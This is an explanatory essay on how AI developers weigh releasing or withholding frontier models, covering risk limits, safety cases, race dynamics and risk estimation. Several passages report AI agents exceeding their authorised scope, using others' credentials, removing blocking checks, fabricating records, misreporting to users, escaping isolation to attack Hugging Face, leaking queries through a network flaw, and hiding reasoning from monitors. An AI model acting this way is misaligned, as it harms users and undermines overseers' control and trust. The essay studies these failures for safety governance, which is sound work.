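Suppose 200 people a year would try a biological attack that kills at least 50 people if it succeeds, and none could succeed without the model. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 1 in 5,000, the model must give each of them less than about a 1 in a million chance of success. If only two people a year would try, each could have a chance of almost 1 in 10,000. No experiment on volunteers could measure probabilities this small, so a developer would have to use a capability threshold it can test, such as whether novices complete a difficult laboratory step more often with the model than without it. To set that threshold, the developer would still have to guess how many people would attempt an attack.

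### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI applied a limit of this kind to a successor to Astra. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described how the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and because of concerns about how it reported back to users. Baronchelli explained that an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, should do only what the user has authorised and tell the user accurately what it did. For example, an agent asked to speed up a website should not change another team's files to do so, and certainly should not hide the change.

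OpenAI kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra available. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December, describes tests of a later model, GPT-6.2, for both kinds of failure: whether agents ignore explicit refusals or attack systems outside their task, and whether they conceal obstacles that kept them from finishing.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but said the company hadn't publicly defined the failures. Baronchelli also supported the decision but said the available information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how far the model's risk was from an acceptable level, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision about a more profitable model.

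The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped weighing benefits. The earlier Astra was still on sale, so users lost only the improvement in the new version, and under the break-even rule even a modest risk could have justified waiting. A clearer test would be a developer withholding a model that offers enormous benefits and has no close substitute.

### Safety cases

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer needs stronger evidence of safety, which it can set out in a safety case. OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training, before any decision about release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents.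 OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report, safety cases are to include stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as intended, and OpenAI accepted that this would slow releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards need a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

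A safety case for one stage can't simply carry over to the next, because the safeguards change. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, it may get access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation no longer contains the model, so its good behaviour matters more. After public release, the company also has to protect the model against users who try to make it cause harm.

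The work of Apollo Research, an outside organisation that OpenAI has hired to assess its models, gives an idea of how such an argument might look. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that Apollo will examine in its assessment, which OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
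- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The strength of the third claim depends on the last. If a model made three attempts and monitors independently caught each one with a probability of 95 percent, the chance of missing all three would be about 1 in 8,000, so a clean record would be good evidence. If the model hid its reasoning and the monitors caught only 10 percent of attempts, they would miss all three 73 percent of the time, and a clean record would be very weak evidence.

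To gather evidence about a model's behaviour, OpenAI runs fixed tests for known failures, watches models during training and real work, and has other AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such searches a core part of its safety cases. It also warns that evidence that was convincing for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

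A good safety case would also state what level of risk is acceptable. Otherwise, a developer could show that its safeguards greatly reduced the risk without showing that they reduced it enough.

### Why withholding does not end the risk

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack the site. 日本時事新聞 reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company didn't plan to release.

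The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could write files to a service that OpenAI used to supply software components, and they used it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

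METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

Refusing to release the model could not have prevented this. Research versions may be riskier than released ones. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gave three reasons for controlling research versions more strictly. They haven't finished the safety training and reviews that release requires. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem. And in training, a model can take huge numbers of actions without a person checking each one.

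After the break-in, OpenAI moved the training of frontier models to systems without internet access and monitored all their output. On 20 September, an agent in training still found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the task continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It can now halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or an automatic system still has to decide to give that order.

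Rules on catastrophic risk don't always cover internal use as fully as release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight. OpenAI's other rules go further, and require safeguards while the company is developing a Critical model. Meta plans regular reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use, because it thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment.

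On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to continue training new ones. Daily Sabah, which relayed the report, says Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit the tests used to reward them, and that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

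Anthropic replied that a model can still be dangerous when only its developer's staff use it, and that it might slow its work or hold back a release despite the cost. The Hugging Face incident supports the first point. Internal-only use protects the public from customers who would misuse a model, but not from the model's own actions on the company's network or from theft of its weights. It also gives the company's staff abilities that nobody else can examine, which is the concern behind *Beware delaying public deployment*.

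Stopping training would prevent a company from creating a more dangerous model, but it would also forgo whatever good that model might have done. It would not make existing models safe, because employees could still connect them to important systems and thieves could still steal them. Withholding a model from release, in turn, would come too late if the model should not have been trained. A developer that wants to limit catastrophic risk therefore needs separate limits for training, internal use and release.

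### The cost of delay and the moving line

People who prefer to weigh benefits object that a fixed limit does not account for the benefits lost by waiting. In the earlier break-even example, safety work cut the chance of losing 2,000 units from 2 to 0.4 percent. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the work takes five years instead of three months. At 10 units a month, the developer would give up 600 units of benefit to prevent 32 units of expected harm, assuming the lost benefits never return. If those benefits are medical treatments, some patients would die because the limit delayed their treatment.

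Supporters can reply that they would set limits only for losses from which people can't recover. If a loss of 2,000 units is serious but recoverable, it belongs in the middle range of HSE's scheme, where costs still count. For a catastrophe that ends civilisation, they accept that a limit will sometimes forbid a release that would have been harmless. This reply narrows the objection, but it doesn't help when waiting could also be catastrophic. A model that might help someone cause a pandemic might also help doctors stop one. If the risks of releasing and withholding the model are both above the limit, the developer still has to compare their probabilities.

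The other objection is that a company can redraw its limits once they begin to cost it money. In 2025, Meta's rules required it to stop developing a critical-risk model and not to release a high-risk one. The corresponding headings in version 2 are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The earlier version also allowed Meta to continue after reducing the risk, and version 2 still requires effective safeguards, so the change is smaller than the headings suggest. Version 2 also adds dangers that arise during development, which makes it stricter in that respect. Still, Meta made both the softer and the stricter changes to its own rules.

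OpenAI's rules have also changed under pressure, though mostly towards more caution. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face break-in, and that it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A rule that nobody could revise would have preserved the weaker controls that failed in July. But a developer could just as easily loosen a rule when a valuable model is waiting for approval.

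Altman and Brockman's proposal has the same weakness. They want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with developers showing adequate safeguards before each new threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that these limits could change as people gain confidence in safety methods, and that OpenAI left open how to enforce them. The company favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

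A limit is harder to move if the company that profits from a release can't change it alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Barez also wants independent oversight. Without a regulator, a developer could still publish each change with its reasons and have an outside body approve it. It could also apply any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, so it never relaxes the rules for a model it has already built.

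## Whether to hold back when rivals do not

A developer that withholds a dangerous model may see a competitor release a similar one a month later. Some people conclude that restraint by a single company achieves little, because its users lose a useful product, the company loses influence over how others build AI, and the danger arrives anyway. Others think the company should still hold back, because the delay gives people time to prepare and other companies may follow its example. They also think a company is responsible for what its own model does, even if a rival's model would have done the same.

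If one company holds back, how much of the danger arrives anyway depends on how soon others have a substitute. Anthropic's chief executive is the best-known defender of the argument about influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

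The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes. If so, a company could fall somewhat behind without losing all its influence, so keeping influence is a weaker reason to match every rival's release.

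### Two developers and a payoff table

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model with weak safeguards. A release earns its developer 5 units, but it also does 4 units of harm to *each* company through accidents and public backlash against the industry. These numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
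| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A releases** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. If B releases, A loses 3 by releasing too and 4 by holding back. A is one unit better off releasing whatever B does, and so is B. So both release and each loses 3, although both would have preferred the top left cell, where both hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

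In this table, holding back alone still does some good. If A holds back while B releases, there is one dangerous release instead of two, and B and the public suffer less harm. But A is worse off for it, and others get most of the benefit.

The claim that the danger will arrive anyway describes a different situation. Suppose the first release does all the harm, reducing each company's payoff by 8 units, and a second release adds none. A company that releases alone gets 5 − 8 = −3, one that holds back alone gets −8, and if both release they each get −3. A should still release if B releases, but if B holds back, A should too, because it then gets 0 instead of −3. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 62.5 percent likely to do so. A developer that believes its restraint would be pointless therefore has good reason to seek reliable assurances from its rivals, and to hold back once it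 has them.

### What a lead or a common rule changes

A company with a clear lead can be better off waiting, even without an agreement. Suppose that, in the first table, three months of work on safeguards would lower the cost to A of its own release from 4 units to 1. If B is about to release, it will take most of A's customers while A waits, and A's earnings will fall from 5 units to 1. Waiting then yields 1 − 1 = 0, compared with 5 − 4 = 1 from immediate release. If B is six months behind, A loses only three months of sales, say 1 unit. Its earnings are then 4 units, and waiting yields 4 − 1 = 3.

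But waiting uses up some of the lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

A rule that binds both companies can work even when neither is ahead. In the first table, a company always gains 1 unit by releasing, so a penalty of 2 units that was sure to be imposed would make holding back the better choice for both. If the authorities caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4 units. A rule that bound only A would leave A with −4 and B with 1, which is why companies and governments worry about who is exempt.

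*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among several teams to build the first transformative AI. A team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping a few tests might be enough to win. Companies that publish their progress to build trust could therefore make a race more dangerous if they have no agreement to slow down.

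### When the most optimistic developer decides

Competition isn't the only reason that dangerous models get released. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider people who all want to do good but can each act without the others' consent. Suppose that five developers could release a certain model, that doing so would be harmful, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

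1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten developers, it is 65 percent. If four developers judge carefully and hold back but a fifth releases, the four can't undo the release, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

One remedy is for developers to do what a majority of them would vote to do. A majority would approve the harmful release only if at least three of the five were wrong, and the chance of that is below 1 percent. A developer can also treat the others' caution as evidence. Suppose it initially thinks a release is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each developer judges safe and harmful releases correctly 90 percent of the time. If it judges the release safe but the other four judge it harmful, it should put the chance of harm above 99 percent.

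This inference fails if the others held back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an unfinished model or too few chips to serve customers. It also fails if everyone relied on the same flawed test. In the extreme case, all five developers are always right or wrong together, so a vote among them is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single developer.

A mistaken release also matters less when the developer can withdraw the model before it does much damage. If every developer had to approve a release, the most pessimistic one would decide. If each of five developers had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmless model harmful, the model would have a 41 percent chance of being blocked.

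The Brown University students released their copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI and Connor Leahy were holding back their own versions. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, which makes harmful releases more likely. That alone doesn't show that the students were wrong, because the most optimistic developer may still be right in a particular case.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the policy that replaced its pause pledge in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. This fits the example in which a company can reasonably wait only when its rival is well behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's broader reasoning, which is that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless.

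The new condition has a weakness: it lets Anthropic continue when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's own staff would presumably also have to judge how large its lead is. A defender could answer that an unconditional promise is of little use if competition would force the company to break it, and that customers and governments can plan better around a weaker promise that the company will keep.

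Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches attributes a similar pledge to Anthropic and says the company would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair if "others" means every company, but the pledge could matter a good deal if the word means only the two or three closest competitors, especially where the first release would do most of the harm.

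OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

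The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other. By itself, though, it still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of misuse and a careless rival's stop 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 55 percent and still be more protective than the rival, and so could every other company with such a clause. The condition about overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but only if OpenAI can measure the risk it adds. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, so the 2025 wording may not reflect what it would do now.

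### From a staff letter to common limits

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, it urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios described a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

In January, Amodei favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September, he thought companies had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

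He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn more from current models, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reply to people who ask what a delay would be for, although it assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to later ones.

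His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to match it, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also agreed that a slower pace was needed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in his reply.

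The second step has a legal problem, because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks but that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating. According to Lawfare, this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei wanted waivers from antitrust law, while Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. Both positions make sense. A company can admit evaluators or publish its methods on its own, but an agreement with rivals on when to train the next model carries more legal risk.

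On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a more specific agreement in his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they reached a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone, reported in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He thought AI might help discover fundamentally better training methods as soon as 2027, after which progress could outpace safety work.

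The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they would be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model would be about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

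That range is a projection, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. His essay also did not announce an agreement between companies. According to IBTimes Australia, he left open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. Until those details are settled, a company can support the idea without accepting any particular constraint. OpenAI did disclose years of data on its training progress, which competitors could use to check a future agreement. But in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the same information could intensify the race if no agreement follows.

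### What the companies did

The actual pauses were shorter than these proposals called for, and each company decided on its own. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks in August. By early September, Anthropic had also halted some reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic appears to have followed OpenAI's example, but it might have paused anyway, because both companies had recently found their agents taking unauthorised actions online. Later in September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after another security failure, and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

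Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic went further in November, postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also introduced a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety research.

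Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Outside evaluators had also started work there. Amodei described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, but it is only a little over a tenth of a year, and in September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

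Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify even this much, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the company used the time well.

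Commercial releases continued through the autumn. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic then held back general release of some newer ones until it could better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic's delay evidently didn't lead Google to stop releasing models.

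These episodes are evidence that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, though index funds were also buying the stock that day. They provide little evidence about whether a company could stop for a year, which would probably drive away far more customers and staff.

### The case for binding rules and the case against slowing down

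Amodei concluded that voluntary action isn't enough, because one company that ignores safety could endanger everybody. In his November essay, he called for a law that would apply only to the leading developers. Diario TI reports that it would make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could also block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei, like Pachocki, did not say where the thresholds should be.

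Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition worsens the risks but thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. He also objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. In the payoff table, an observer who can only report a release does not change the payoffs unless customers or courts respond to the report.

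Some opponents distrust the regulator more than the companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei talks a lot about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also fears that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Limiting the law to the leading developers would spare small companies only until they caught up.

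According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports leaving decisions to companies that know their models' faults. If each company can see a specific problem and has reason to fix it, a common pace would only delay the models that are ready. But the payoff table shows why this approach may fail when much of the harm falls on others, since a company can understand the danger and still gain by releasing.

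Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down because he thought it would give China a competitive advantage, and later called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The concern about China deserves a serious answer even from people who reject the rest. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would shrink by six months, or at least half. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than faster American development could reasonably oppose a slowdown that binds only American companies.

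Amodei also opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine slower development with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so that Chinese companies slow down too. But these controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them contain an accident but doesn't require either country to slow down.

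## How well risks and benefits can be estimated, and by whom

Everyone who decides on a release needs estimates. Even a developer that refuses to weigh benefits against a catastrophe has to estimate whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers usually start from test scores, which are only indirect evidence of effects in the world. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory, and someone who gains a dangerous skill may never want to hurt anybody. Benefits are also uncertain, since a tool that millions of people use may do little to improve their lives.

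### From test scores to what people can do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, while the rest had no AI. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

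The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.759). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent (p = 0.059). The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

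This result doesn't show that the models were safe. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The participants were also far from the most capable users. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Two new models came out during the trial, and the leading models of late 2026 are more than a year newer than most of those it tested.

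The trial doesn't show that newer models are dangerous either. The pooled interval is consistent with no effect, and the researchers left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents to participants. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but that would not remove every difficulty. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

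The same generation of models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so a developer that relied on those scores would have expected the models to help novices much more than the trial found. In other fields, tests can underestimate the risk. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, without depending on a person's manual skill, and OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an Anthropic paper of November 2026 which argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times.

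### From ability to expected harm

Even a perfect measure of what people can do with a model would not show how many of them will try to cause harm or how much their victims will lose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate these quantities. Analysts break a type of attack down into parameters, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and assign a test to each one. Experts then estimate what each parameter would be if a model could solve the test's tasks up to a given level of difficulty. The method relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear power industry sometimes does, because nobody has a formula that converts test scores directly into risk.

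*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method with nine cybersecurity experts. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses has ten risk factors and five levels of test difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They also wrote down their reasons and later gave a second, final set of estimates.

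This approach lets a critic see which number made an estimate high or low and replace it. But the experts were a small convenience sample, and modest errors grow when a model multiplies several guesses. Suppose expected harm is the product of four numbers, and a typical estimate of each is wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If the experts overestimated all four numbers by a factor of two for the same reason, the product is sixteen times too high.

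The laboratory trial allowed a rare comparison of expert forecasts with a result. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both figures were far too high. The forecasts also implied that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out. A risk model that used the forecast percentages would have greatly overstated how many novices could do the work with or without AI.

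Better methods can correct some of these errors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure, and recommends Bayesian methods that start from the experts' judgement and adjust it as new test results arrive. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that these procedures are expensive and that experts are hard to find, because few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Some wanted to find out whether language models could replace the experts, an approach that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores. Language models are cheap and can give consistent answers, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy when one model produces all of the panel's answers.

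Analysts can't check estimates of catastrophic risk by counting cases. If the yearly risk stayed constant, people would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 per year. Estimates will therefore continue to depend on reasoning about how a catastrophe would happen and on evidence about each step.

### From use to benefit

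Benefits should be easier to measure than risks, since researchers can study ordinary users without endangering anyone. But people often report how much they use AI, or how much faster they finish a task, as if that were the benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared AI users with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code led programmers to save 40 percent more changes. The increase reached 140 percent when they added interactive agents, and 180 percent when they added autonomous ones.

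Much less of the extra coding activity reached users. According to MIT Sloan, it led to about 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that each is a poor substitute for the other.

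A standard production formula shows how strong that limit is. Let *A* be the output of a step that AI speeds up, such as writing code, and *P* the output of a step that people still do, such as deciding what to build. If both start at 1 and are equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives total output of

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½P⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises *A* to 2.8 and *P* stays at 1, total output rises by 24 percent, and even an infinite *A* would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are invented, but with any similar weights, faster coding soon stops helping much unless the human work becomes faster too.

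Coding tools can still have benefits that these results don't measure. A better app may take users from a worse one, which makes people better off without increasing total usage. A company that releases the same software with fewer hours of work also benefits, though its release count stays the same. Still, a developer that entered the 180 percent figure as the benefit of its model would overstate what users have received so far.

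The biology trial may have had a similar bottleneck, since AI helped people get further but didn't noticeably help them finish. If a developer argues that hands-on work will limit misuse, it should also check whether human work limits the benefits it claims.

Some medical benefits are well measured. In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, involving about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, an AI system rated each X-ray for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would examine it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists examined every X-ray without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent less reading work. Earlier detection should save some lives, but these figures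 don't show how many, and some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient. The system was also built for one job, so its success is a good reason to use it in clinics but doesn't help much in deciding whether to release a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code.

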